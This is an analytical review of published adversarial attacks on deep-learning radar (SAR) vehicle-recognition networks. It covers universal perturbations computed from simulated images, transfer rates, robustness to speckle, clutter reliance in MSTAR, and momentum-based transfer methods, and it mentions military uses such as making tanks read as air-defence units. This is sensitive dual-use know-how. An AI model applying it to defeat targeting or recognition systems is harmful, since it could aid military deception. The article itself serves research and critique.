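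They then computed four patterns on each surrogate. DeepFool-UAP, DF-UAP and CosSim-UAP each made five passes through the 2,160 simulated images. GD-UAP used no images and ran for up to 300 steps on the surrogate alone, although the surrogate had learned from simulated images. They tested each of the 32 resulting patterns on all eight victims, for a total of 256 combinations.

Every test used the 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight victim networks classify correctly. Images that at least one network misclassified probably lie closer to a decision boundary, so fooling ratios on the full test set of 2,425 images might be somewhat higher.

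AConvNet takes the 88 × 88 chip, while the other seven networks take 224 × 224 inputs, so the chip must be enlarged about two and a half times in each dimension. A pattern computed on one of those seven has 50,176 values instead of 7,744. When the surrogate and victim took different input sizes, Peng and colleagues resized the pattern by bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new value as a weighted average of its neighbours.

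### Fooling ratios on real images

DeepFool-UAP failed to transfer from simulated to real images. This is probably because it adds up the smallest steps that cross the surrogate's decision boundaries, and a victim model trained on other images has different boundaries.

The other three algorithms worked. At ε = 16/255, Peng and colleagues report average fooling ratios of 62.4% for CosSim-UAP, 58.4% for DF-UAP and 49.8% for GD-UAP over all 64 pairs of surrogate and victim. The best single pattern, which CosSim-UAP produced on a MobileNetV2 surrogate, averaged 64.6% over the eight victims, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

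Peng and colleagues could identify that pattern only because they had tested all of them on the victims, which their attacker cannot do. The averages over all surrogates are therefore a better guide to what an attacker should expect. For CosSim-UAP the difference is only about two percentage points, and Peng and colleagues found that the fooling ratio generally depends much more on the victim and the algorithm than on the surrogate. The choice of surrogate matters more for GD-UAP. Its best surrogate, VGG11, gave 61.3%, 11.5 points above its average, but an attacker would have no obvious reason to choose VGG11.

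The average for the best CosSim-UAP pattern also rose with the perturbation budget, from 36.8% at ε = 8/255 to 73.6% at 24/255 (both calculated from the figures for each network) and 79.3% at 32/255.

The table gives the fooling ratios at ε = 16/255 for each victim, using the best surrogate for each algorithm. It orders the victims by their sensitivity to random noise. The noise average is an arithmetic mean, and the other averages match those Peng and colleagues report.

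| Victim | Uniform noise | GD-UAP | DF-UAP | CosSim-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| VGG11 | 6.4% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| AlexNet | 24.5% | 65.0% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4% | 82.7% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
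| Average | 26.7% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 64.6% |

AConvNet, the one network designed for radar images, resisted all three patterns best. Peng and colleagues suspect that rescaling, rather than the network's design, explains this. The patterns in the table all come from surrogates with 224 × 224 inputs, and shrinking them to 88 × 88 for AConvNet blurs their fine detail, which may have weakened the attack.

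### How much of this is ordinary noise

Uniform noise within the same budget fools the eight victim networks on 26.7% of images on average. How much the patterns improve on noise varies by network, which a single average over all eight obscures. On ShuffleNetV2, DF-UAP's fooling rate is less than four percentage points higher than that of noise. On AConvNet and SqueezeNet, which noise barely affects, the patterns fool the networks on between a third and a half of the images.

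At larger budgets, the noise sometimes does better than the attack. With ε = 24/255, uniform noise fools ShuffleNetV2 on 85.1% of images, while the three computed patterns fool it on between 80.9% and 83.2%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some networks are sensitive to noise, but they defend the attack by arguing that noise works only on particular models, whereas the computed patterns affect all eight.

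The comparison also favours the patterns more than it appears to, because it matches only the largest change to any pixel. Adam, the optimiser that computed the patterns, had a step size of 0.1, and the limit ε is 0.063 (16 grey levels). A single full step can therefore carry a pixel from zero past the limit, and most pixels probably ended up close to +ε or −ε. A pattern with every pixel at the limit has a root-mean-square size of 16 grey levels, while uniform noise with the same limit has one of only ε/√3, or about 9. The study's other baseline, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε/3, is weaker still and averaged 11.8% (arithmetic).

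Noise as strong as such a pattern would need limits of about ±28 grey levels. Peng and colleagues did not test that value, but their results for ±24 and ±32 lie on either side of it. The victims fall into two groups (all averages are arithmetic):

| Victims | CosSim-UAP, ±16 | Noise, ±16 | Noise, ±24 | Noise, ±32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet50, VGG11 | 54.1% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
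| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121, ShuffleNetV2 | 77.7% | 60.1% | 77.7% | 86.5% |

AlexNet lies between the groups, with 67.4% for the pattern and 42.0% to 52.8% for the stronger noise. For MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 and ShuffleNetV2, the pattern may do no more than equally strong random noise would. It is still useful to an attacker because it stays within a smaller limit per pixel and is presumably harder to see. But many of the errors behind the 64.6% come from these three networks, and those errors mainly show that the networks are fragile.

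The best evidence for the attack comes from the first group, where a pattern computed without any real radar images fools the networks on about half of the test images. Noise of similar strength fools them on roughly a tenth. Something the surrogates learned from simulated bulldozers and cars evidently carries over to networks that classify real military vehicles.

### Interference with the pattern

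A real imaging process would distort a perturbation. Peng and colleagues mention unsteady flight, the atmosphere and speckle among the possible disturbances. They tested four simpler kinds of interference: additive white noise, multiplicative noise with a truncated exponential distribution to simulate speckle, a Gaussian filter and a median filter. Over areas of 7 × 7 pixels, the Gaussian filter smooths the image with a weighted average and the median filter with the middle value.

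The table shows the average fooling ratios over the eight victims at ε = 16/255, again using the best surrogate for each algorithm. The averages with interference are arithmetic means.

| Interference | CosSim-UAP | DF-UAP | GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Additive noise | 62.8% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Multiplicative noise | 49.3% | 47.4% | 42.9% |
| Gaussian filter | 59.1% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
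| Median filter | 64.2% | 63.9% | 60.6% |

Speckle-like noise weakens the attack most, lowering each pattern's result by 15 to 18 points. The loss is greatest on the four networks that tolerate random noise, where the attack had been most convincing. CosSim-UAP's average on those networks falls from 54.1% to 33.2%, and its result on AConvNet alone falls from 45.3% to 20.6%. On ShuffleNetV2 it falls only from 77.4% to 71.9%. A weaker pattern loses proportionally more, and at ε = 8/255 the average over all eight networks drops from 36.8% to 19.9% (arithmetic).

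Median filtering raises the fooling ratio of DF-UAP from 38.3% to 55.0% on AConvNet and from 43.0% to 55.3% on SqueezeNet. The filter probably damages the image rather than strengthening the perturbation. A vehicle in a radar image consists largely of small bright points, which a median filter removes. The published results do not include the error rate for filtered images without a perturbation, which is needed to separate the two effects. They also lack this control for multiplicative noise, so some of the errors that remain under speckle-like noise may be due to the noise itself.

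Peng and colleagues call the robustness of their patterns impressive, which seems fair for additive noise and the Gaussian filter. The results for speckle, the process most specific to radar, are less favorable to the attacker. The tests do not cover errors in the radar's motion or focusing.

### A second test with paired images

The 2022 experiment includes no surrogates trained on real images, so it doesn't measure what the attacker loses by using simulated ones. The same group made this comparison in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024). They used SAMPLE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that contains 1,345 pairs of images. Each pair has a real radar image of a vehicle and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The dataset covers ten vehicle types, only some of which are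 in MSTAR, and includes American vehicles such as the M1 tank and the M35 truck.

The researchers trained one ResNet-18 surrogate on the simulated images and another on the real ones. They attacked eleven victims, all trained on real images, including newer designs such as vision transformers. With ε = 16/255, the average fooling ratios for universal patterns were as follows:

| Algorithm | Surrogate trained on real images | Surrogate trained on simulated images |
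|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 47.5% | 28.2% |
| CosSim-UAP | 48.0% | 25.7% |

Replacing the real images with simulated ones therefore reduced the attack's effect by 40% to 47%. Four image-specific attacks in the same test lost 46% to 52%, so the change seems to weaken universal patterns no more than image-specific ones. There are methods for narrowing the gap, and the 2024 paper proposes one.

Success rates of 26% to 28% are far below the 64.6% of 2022, even though the attacker had access to simulated images of the same vehicles that the victim networks recognise. Much of the difference probably comes from the victim networks. Uniform noise fooled the 2024 networks on only 0.13% of images on average. The rate fell from 62.9% in 2022 to 1.0% for DenseNet121 and from 44.4% to zero for MobileNetV2, and it was also zero for a smaller version of ShuffleNetV2. Sensitivity to noise must therefore depend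 on how the researchers trained and tested the networks, not only on their architecture.

The 2024 experiments differed from the 2022 ones in several ways. The networks all took 64 × 64 inputs, the images covered azimuth angles from 10° to 80° instead of the full circle, and the victims were trained on every test image, because the researchers used all the available data for training. Networks are usually more certain about images they have trained on, which may have made these victims unusually hard to fool. The 2022 victims may also have been unusually easy to fool. Subtracting the effect of noise from both results, as a rough correction, leaves about 38 points for CosSim-UAP in 2022 and about 26 in 2024, a much smaller gap than the one between the headline figures.

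The second study supports the suspicion that rescaling caused AConvNet's apparent resistance in 2022. With equal input sizes and the simulated-image surrogate, a standard image-specific attack fooled AConvNet on 22.1% of images, close to the average of 25.0%, and six of the other ten victims resisted it better. This test did not involve universal patterns.

Peng and colleagues describe the 2024 paper as the first to study attacks from simulated to real radar images, which is true for paired images. The 2022 study had already tried such attacks with universal patterns, under the harder condition that the surrogate's vehicles differ from the victim's, and the 2024 paper cites it for that case.

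In *SAIPAS*, a study of simulated attacks with metal corner reflectors, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that an attack can transfer less well when the surrogate's data differ from the victim's. In a revised version, they describe *Towards data-free and model-agnostic black-box attacks against SAR-ATR* (Zhang, Li and Zhao, 2026) as an attempt to overcome this difference by varying the inputs and the features that the surrogate extracts from them.

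### What "fully black-box" leaves out

The attacker doesn't need the victim model or its training data, but still has to know the sensor. For MSTAR, anyone can look up the frequency, resolution and imaging mode. The mode is spotlight, which means the radar keeps its beam on one patch of ground as it flies past.

For a radar in service, the attacker would have to find them out. Peng and colleagues (2024) suggest using intelligence reports and analysis of the radar's signals. The direction the signals come from would give an aircraft's viewing geometry, and published orbital data would give a satellite's. Peng and colleagues also point out that the vehicles in the images normally belong to the attacker, who knows their shape and materials and can therefore model them better than an outsider could.

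All of this seems within reach of a capable military, but it is less clear what happens if the attacker gets some of it wrong. Neither study computed universal patterns with the wrong frequency or resolution, and the 2024 paper leaves mismatches in the imaging algorithm, settings and geometry to future work. It reports that adding speckle to the simulated training images, or blurring them, had little effect on the success of attacks. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that a simulation must, above all, reproduce the target's structure accurately.

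The "black-box" experiment also helped the attacker by using the same training procedure for the surrogate and victim models, and by cropping their images to the same size and scaling the brightness to the same range. A real recognition system might scale brightness differently or also use the phase of the echoes. Its designers would not tell the attacker, and neither study shows how well a pattern works despite such differences.

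The researchers also had access to the pixels. They added δ directly to the victim network's input, aligned with the edges of the chip. A detector sets those edges, and an outsider would not know their position in advance. For seven of the eight victims in 2022, the input was the enlarged 224 × 224 image, so the pattern could contain detail finer than one pixel of the radar image. Even someone who could edit the radar's image files could not reproduce that detail. Lemeire and colleagues, whose simulated attacker also knows the radar's technical specifications, note that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system.

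## Which targets are misread, and why

In the 2022 fully black-box study, the pattern fooled eight networks on 64.6% of MSTAR images, but it affected some vehicle types far more than others. On average, the networks misclassified 97% of 2S1 howitzer images but only 16% of T-72 tank images. They also gave most of the misclassified images one of a few labels. Researchers have suggested two causes: features that the pattern itself excites in a network, and the networks' reliance on the ground around a vehicle.

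### Differences between vehicle types

The table gives the fooling ratio for each vehicle type, in percent, from *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*. Each type has 100 test images, so the percentage for a single network is also the number of images that fooled it.

| Vehicle | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | AConvNet | ShuffleNetV2 | SqueezeNet | Average |
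|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 92 | 97.1 |
| D7 | 98 | 89 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 86 | 94.0 |
| BTR-60 | 99 | 89 | 89 | 98 | 98 | 70 | 98 | 86 | 90.9 |
| ZIL-131 | 77 | 67 | 87 | 98 | 92 | 58 | 97 | 68 | 80.5 |
| T-62 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 25 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 72 | 80.1 |
| BRDM-2 | 89 | 69 | 80 | 91 | 92 | 46 | 95 | 44 | 75.8 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 88 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 59.4 |
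| BMP-2 | 10 | 13 | 66 | 63 | 8 | 55 | 4 | 27 | 30.8 |
| BTR-70 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 37 | 38 | 0 | 80 | 2 | 21.4 |
| T-72 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |

In 62 of the 80 combinations of vehicle and network, the pattern fools the network on either at least 80% of the images or at most 20%. A network's average fooling rate therefore depends mainly on how many vehicle types fall into each group. AlexNet's average is 14.4 percentage points higher than VGG11's. The ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun alone accounts for 8.8 of those points, because AlexNet misclassifies 88 images of the gun and VGG11 misclassifies none.

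Two other algorithms, DF-UAP and GD-UAP, gave similar results for the ZSU-23-4. With either one, VGG11 misclassified no images of the vehicle and AConvNet at most two, while DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 misclassified at least 98. GD-UAP used a different surrogate and no images to make its perturbation, so the differences between vehicle types seem to come more from the victim networks and their training data than from the pattern.

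These results don't carry over to other data. In the table, ResNet50 misclassified 89% of the BTR-60 images. But in *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), which used simulated images, every attack tested, including a universal perturbation, failed against ResNet50 on the same vehicle.

The wrong labels are just as unevenly distributed. AlexNet misclassified 88 images of the ZSU-23-4, labelling 62 as T-72, 22 as ZIL-131 and 4 as BMP-2. BMP-2 was a dominant label for all eight networks, and T-72 for all but DenseNet121, the only network that misclassified many T-72 images (all 100 of them). Peng and colleagues contrast this with image-specific attacks, where the wrong label depends strongly on the vehicle. The D7 bulldozer, for example, is mostly mistaken for a ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 or T-62.

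Dominant labels tend to belong to vehicles that are seldom misclassified under attack, because a pattern that pushes every image towards "T-72" leaves a real T-72 with its correct label, as in the linear example. The class with the second-largest rise in score can gain images from the other eight and still lose some of its own to the class with the largest rise. This may explain why the BMP-2 is a dominant label for DenseNet121 even though the network misclassifies 63 of the 100 BMP-2 images, often as T-62s.

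### The spurious-feature hypothesis

Peng and colleagues propose a mechanism for these results, which has four steps:

1. As the pattern passes through a network, it excites strong features that have nothing to do with the vehicle.
2. These spurious features merge with those of the vehicle.
3. The mixture may support neither the true label nor the label the network would give the pattern alone. It supports a few other labels, and these become the dominant ones.
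4. If a vehicle type's own features agree with those of the pattern, its images keep their label. If they do not, nearly the whole type moves to a dominant label.

The experiments establish that errors concentrate on a few labels, that images of one type tend to be either all misread or all read correctly, and that a pattern from one surrogate produces similar dominant labels in eight separately trained networks. These results fit the hypothesis, but its first two steps remain conjecture because the study reports no measurements of what happens inside the networks. Research on photographs has compared a network's internal responses to the pattern, the clean image and their sum, and the same could be done for radar chips.

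The fourth step is hard to test because Peng and colleagues give no independent way to tell whether a vehicle's features "agree" with the pattern. The only sign of agreement is that the vehicle resists the attack. A simpler account, in which the pattern shifts the scores of the ten classes by roughly fixed amounts, as in the linear example, would also fit most of the results without any special mixing of features.

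Uniform random noise alone fools DenseNet121 and ShuffleNetV2 on most images, but the study doesn't list the labels those images receive. If noise also produced mostly "BMP-2" and "T-72", these would be the networks' default labels for damaged images, and the pattern's features would explain little about the errors.

Results are somewhat different for photographs, where networks with 1,000 classes often give most perturbed images the same label, as VGG16 did with "brain coral". Peng and colleagues suggest that radar networks learn different features from simulated images than from real ones, so a pattern that supports one label in the surrogate supports several in the victim. That is plausible, but the brain-coral pattern was also computed on the same network it was used to attack, and that network had a hundred times as many labels as the radar networks. Separating these factors would require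 computing a pattern directly on a radar network trained with MSTAR and counting its dominant labels.

### How much networks rely on the background

The second suspected cause is a flaw in the MSTAR dataset, where the ground around a vehicle gives information about the vehicle's type when it should not. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared the same clutter (radar echoes from the surroundings).

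Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, measured the effect on a network based on AlexNet. They trained it on complete MSTAR images, then divided each test image into target, shadow and clutter and blacked out one or two of these regions. The table shows the share of images the network still classified correctly, with four vehicles as examples.

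| Visible regions | All ten types | BTR-70 | ZIL-131 | T-72 | ZSU-23-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Target and clutter | 65% | 98% | 74% | 94% | 72% |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 5% | 34% | 17% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| Target only | 34% | 6% | 36% | 16% | 99% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 48% | 0% | 4% |

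Removing the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle. Some of that loss is probably because the training set contained nothing like a vehicle on a black background. The 97% for the ZIL-131 may also be misleading, since Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network might default to this label whenever its confidence is low. They add that clutter can contain information about a vehicle, because some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground.

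Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. Here the contributors are the clutter (C), the target (T) and the shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the true type when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise replaces the rest. For three regions, the contribution of the clutter works out as

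φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

Each bracket is the change in score when the clutter is added to a set of visible regions, and the fractions give equal weight to every order in which the regions can be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, with an arithmetic mean of 36%. Its share was larger than the target's in four of the eight. One of those four, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had the highest test accuracy (98.2%), and its shares were 50% for clutter and 27% for the target.

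Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness, which differs between vehicle types but is similar in each type's training and test images. To remove this clue, they rescaled the clutter so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every image. The clutter's share fell, but networks with many parameters continued to use the clutter. Rescaling leaves the texture of the ground intact, so Li and colleagues conclude that these networks also learn the texture.

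Shaya tested how much a network can learn from the ground alone. He trained networks on MSTAR images with the central 96 × 96 pixels set to zero, which left a frame 16 pixels wide, and they still identified 73.3% of the test vehicles. Networks given only the central 64 × 64 pixels identified 98.5%. That square includes some ground, but Shaya cites an earlier study in which Heiligers and Huizing cut out the vehicle precisely and reached 97.2%. *IRASNet* (2024), however, reports a significant decline when networks train and test on only the target and its shadow.

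The vehicle therefore seems to contain nearly enough information to identify it, at least under the standard test conditions, but ordinary training doesn't make a network depend on that information. The problem persists in newer data such as ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset that covers 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. With a random split of the images, Shaya's networks identified 63.3% of the vehicles from the background alone, compared with 2.5% by chance. When the test images came from new scenes, accuracy on complete images was 22.8%, and hiding the background raised it to 30.8%. Pretraining on radar images made networks rely more on the background. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, identified 79.2% of MSTAR vehicles from the background, almost six percentage points more than Shaya's main network.

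The masking experiments leave little doubt that MSTAR backgrounds reveal the vehicle type and that many networks use this information. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) base an attack on the same premise in *SRAW-Attack*. Two earlier papers give the background a smaller role. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports a network trained on MSTAR that classified vehicles from target information only, and *ULAN* (2022) describes clutter as having little relevance to the result. Heiligers and Huizing also used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that influenced a decision, and according to Shaya they found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten types. Networks trained in different ways probably differ in how much they rely on clutter, as Li and colleagues' range from 27% to 50% suggests.

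### Whether the background explains universal perturbations

If a network relies on background cues, one pattern could work on many images. Clutter fills most of a radar chip and looks much the same from one image to the next, whereas the vehicle's bright points move with the aspect angle. A fixed change to the clutter would so have a similar effect in almost every image. The same change could also fool several networks if they had learned the same cues from the same ground.

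The surrogates in the 2022 study, however, had little opportunity to learn such background cues. Their simulated training set showed every vehicle equally often on the same three backgrounds, so the type of ground did not help identify the vehicle. The patterns still transferred, so although they may happen to disturb background cues in the victims, they cannot have come from a background cue that surrogate and victim shared.

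The differences between vehicle types are also hard to explain by disturbed background cues. If the pattern worked mainly that way, it should fool a network most often on vehicles the network recognises from the ground around them. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised 70% of BTR-70 images from clutter alone, yet the pattern fools Peng and colleagues' AlexNet on only 2% of BTR-70 images. The same clutter test gave 0% for the T-62 and the D7, but the pattern fools AlexNet on 100% and 98% of their images. The comparison is rough because the two networks share a basic design but were trained differently.

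*ULAN* provides more direct evidence that an attack can do without most of the background. It limits a universal perturbation to the region around the target, a quarter of the image or less, and reports about the same success as with patterns that cover the whole image. Kim, Han and colleagues caution that an attack on the target region alone may overfit the surrogate model and work less well on the victim. If so, the background would matter more for transfer than for the attack itself.

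The number of training images per vehicle gives one reason to suspect the background. The three vehicles that resist best, the T-72, BTR-70 and BMP-2, have 232 or 233 images each, while the other seven have between 256 and 299. Because their counts are so similar, the radar may have recorded these three together, perhaps over the same ground. A pattern that made any ground look more like theirs would then push other vehicles towards their labels and have little effect on these three. This is a guess, and Peng and colleagues do not examine it. One could test it by adding only the part of the pattern that covers the ground, then only the part that covers the vehicle, and comparing the errors for each vehicle type.

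On present evidence, relying on the background probably makes these networks easier to disturb, but it's unlikely to be the main reason one pattern works on so many images and models.

### Patterns that affect only chosen classes

Peng and colleagues note that an attack that causes errors in almost every class could make a human operator suspicious. If the software reported a mixed column as T-72s and BMP-2s, an operator might find that odd, or might take it for an ordinary armoured unit. Neither Peng's group nor the researchers who proposed a remedy tested whether operators would notice.

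The remedy is a class-discriminative universal perturbation, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues developed for photographs in *CD-UAP* (2020). The attacker still adds one pattern to every image but designs it to change the network's classification only for chosen classes. A pattern computed only on images of those classes can also cause errors on the others. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on the chosen classes and by 53.7 on the others. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) likewise reports that a pattern made for one class is very effective against other classes.

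Zhang and colleagues therefore draw half of each training batch from the chosen classes and half from the rest, and minimise the sum of two losses:

L = max( z_c(x + δ) − max_{i≠c} z_i(x + δ), 0 ) for chosen classes

L = H( f(x + δ), f(x) ) for all others

Here z_i is the score for class i, c is the class the network predicts for the clean image, and H is the cross-entropy between the outputs with and without the pattern. The first loss falls to zero once another class overtakes c, so the algorithm stops adjusting the pattern for images that the network already misclassifies. The second penalises any change in the outputs for the remaining classes. With both losses, accuracy in the CIFAR-100 experiment fell by 48.8 points on the chosen classes and 17.3 on the others.

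The method worked better on CIFAR-10, which, like MSTAR, has ten classes. A pattern aimed at five of them cut a ResNet20's accuracy by 81.5 points on those five and by 10.2 on the rest. Results on ImageNet varied with the choice of classes. A pattern aimed at aircraft cut ResNet152's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and by 16.1 on everything else. One aimed at space objects cut VGG16's accuracy by 20.0 points on those objects and by 18.5 on everything else, so it affected both groups almost equally.

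In a later version, the double targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes it as using one pattern to give a particular class a particular false label. Peng and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further research, a military use in which tanks are classified as air-defence units and other vehicles keep their labels. There appear to be no published radar results for either kind of pattern.

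A fully black-box attacker would also have to rely on a pattern transferring between networks, which was unreliable even for photographs. In *CD-UAP*, a pattern computed on VGG16 lowered ResNet50's accuracy on the chosen classes by only 2.0 points. A pattern computed on ResNet152 lowered VGG16's accuracy by 54.7 points on the chosen classes, but also by 25.4 points on the classes it was meant to leave unaffected. For radar, the attacker would need simulated images of both the vehicles to be misread and those to be left alone. Unlike in the 2022 attack, the attacker would therefore have to guess which types the victim network recognises.

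## Why perturbations transfer between models, and how attackers increase transfer

A perturbation computed on a surrogate works on the victim only if both networks make similar mistakes, as networks trained for the same task often do. According to *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Chen and colleagues found early on that adversarial examples transfer well between quite different SAR recognition models. But success depends heavily on the surrogate and the algorithm. In one comparison on MSTAR, the average success rate ranged from 6% to 63%.

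### Why a perturbation carries over

The linear tank-and-truck classifier gives a simple account of transfer. Suppose the surrogate has weights w and the victim has weights v. The attacker's pattern δ = ε·sign(w) shifts the victim's score by

v·δ = ε·Σ vᵢ·sign(wᵢ)

Changing a pixel helps the attack if the two models' weights for that pixel have the same sign, and hinders it if the signs differ. If all weights have magnitude m and the signs agree on a share q of the n pixels, the shift is ε·m·n·(2q − 1).

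With the earlier values (7,744 pixels, weights of 0.01 and ε = 16/255), the pattern raises the surrogate's score by 4.9. If the two models' weights have the same sign at 60% of the pixels, it raises the victim's score by 0.97, a fifth as much but still about 18 times the typical shift from random noise of the same strength. At 50% agreement the effect disappears. Slight similarity between two networks can therefore make a pattern much more effective than noise, but the victim would still classify a truck with a score of −3 as a truck.

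Perturbations may transfer between real networks for several reasons. The networks separate the same classes, so their decision boundaries may have similar orientations. They may also rely on the same features, such as a vehicle's bright points, and networks trained on the same images can learn the same accidental cues. Experiments rarely distinguish between these causes.

*TAN* (Meng Du and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study by Papernot and colleagues, which found that adversarial examples can transfer even between models with different architectures or training sets. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared training data, though sharing it probably helps. In the 2024 experiment, universal patterns lost nearly half their effect when the surrogate was trained on simulated images, although flaws in the simulation may explain some of that loss.

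Similar architectures do not guarantee good transfer. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, tested their attack between ten networks trained on MSTAR. Perturbations computed on ResNet18 fooled ResNet50, a larger network from the same family, on 25.0% of images, while those computed on VGG16, which has a quite different design, fooled ResNet50 on 78.5%. Transfer between VGG16 and AlexNet also depended on direction. VGG16's perturbations fooled AlexNet on 69.5% of images, but AlexNet's fooled VGG16 on only 23.5%. In the linear example, sign agreement is the same in both directions, so similarity alone can't explain this difference.

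### Architectures, datasets and sensors

Claims of successful transfer can refer to quite different tests. In the easiest, the surrogate and victim networks have different architectures but are trained on the same images. A harder test also changes the training data. The hardest would use images from one radar to attack a network trained on images from another, with a different frequency, resolution or viewing geometry.

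| Study | Surrogate's training images | Victim's training images | Is the victim's data withheld from the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng Du and colleagues | MSTAR | MSTAR | No |
| Wan and colleagues | MSTAR or FUSAR-Ship | The same dataset | No |
| Kim and colleagues | MSTAR | MSTAR | No |
| *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* | Simulated, mostly other vehicle types | MSTAR | Yes |
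| Peng and colleagues (2024) | Simulated, same vehicle types | Real images of those vehicles | Yes, in the main test |

None of these studies tests transfer between two real radars. Wan and colleagues come closest by using two datasets, MSTAR from an aircraft and FUSAR-Ship from the Gaofen-3 satellite, but they attack the networks for each dataset separately. The simulated images in the 2022 study imitate images from MSTAR's sensor.

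The three studies whose surrogate and victim models share training data still describe their attacks as black-box. Meng Du and colleagues go further, claiming to attack "without any prior knowledge", although their surrogate and victims were all trained on MSTAR. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* addresses the stricter case, in which the attacker has only synthetic data, and tries to improve the surrogate itself.

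### Changing the input, the features or the optimiser

Wan and colleagues compare computing a perturbation to training a network. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack changes the image to raise it. Just as a network can overfit its training images, a perturbation can overfit the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities that no other network shares. Methods that help networks generalise may therefore also improve transfer.

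One approach is to vary the input during the attack. For photographs, attackers randomly resize or otherwise transform the image before each gradient calculation, which favours perturbations that work on many versions of it. Wan and colleagues adapt this idea to speckle. At each step, with a probability of 50%, they apply

ST(x) = Lee(x) · e^(−z) / (1 − e^(−a))

Lee(x) is a standard filter that reduces speckle, z is random, and a sets the range of the new noise. The surrogate therefore processes the same vehicle repeatedly with different speckle, and a perturbation that depends on the original speckle stops working. This addresses a weakness of the 2022 universal patterns, whose effect was reduced more by speckle-like noise than by any other interference.

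Other attacks target a network's intermediate features instead of its final scores. If F(x) is the output of a middle layer, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

Lemeire and colleagues trace this idea to Zhou and colleagues (2018), who observed that a larger distance in the intermediate features improves transfer. This is probably because networks for the same task are more alike in the features their middle layers detect than in how their last layers turn those features into scores. Lemeire and colleagues also describe a 2023 radar attack that combines intermediate features with the low-frequency part of the perturbed image. The low frequencies hold the target's main structure, while fine detail is presumably more specific to one network.

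Momentum changes the optimiser. A plain iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and can get stuck in a local optimum that suits only that network. The momentum attack MI-FGSM also keeps a running total of earlier gradients:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1}) )

Here J is the classification loss, μ controls how quickly older gradients fade, and α is the step size. The clip keeps the change to each pixel within the budget. Gradient directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out.

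Wan and colleagues combine their speckle transformation with two changes to the optimiser in TBAA. One change looks a step ahead before calculating the gradient. The other, quasi-hyperbolic momentum, mixes the current gradient with a running average. With the published settings, this momentum can have little effect, so TBAA's advantage must come almost entirely from its other parts. The average starts at zero and gains only 0.1% of the current gradient per step, so after ten steps it makes up at most about 2% of the mixture (arithmetic).

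### How much depends on the surrogate

Wan and colleagues used each of their ten MSTAR networks in turn as the surrogate. They set ε to 0.06 (about 15 grey levels) and computed a separate perturbation for every image. The table shows averages of their results. The first two columns of figures show how often attacks built on each network fooled the other nine, and the last shows how often TBAA fooled that network when it was the victim.

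| Network | As surrogate, MI-FGSM | As surrogate, TBAA | As victim, TBAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 45.6% | 63.0% | 25.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 37.7% | 53.3% | 28.0% |
| MobileViTv2 | 24.3% | 43.1% | 32.4% |
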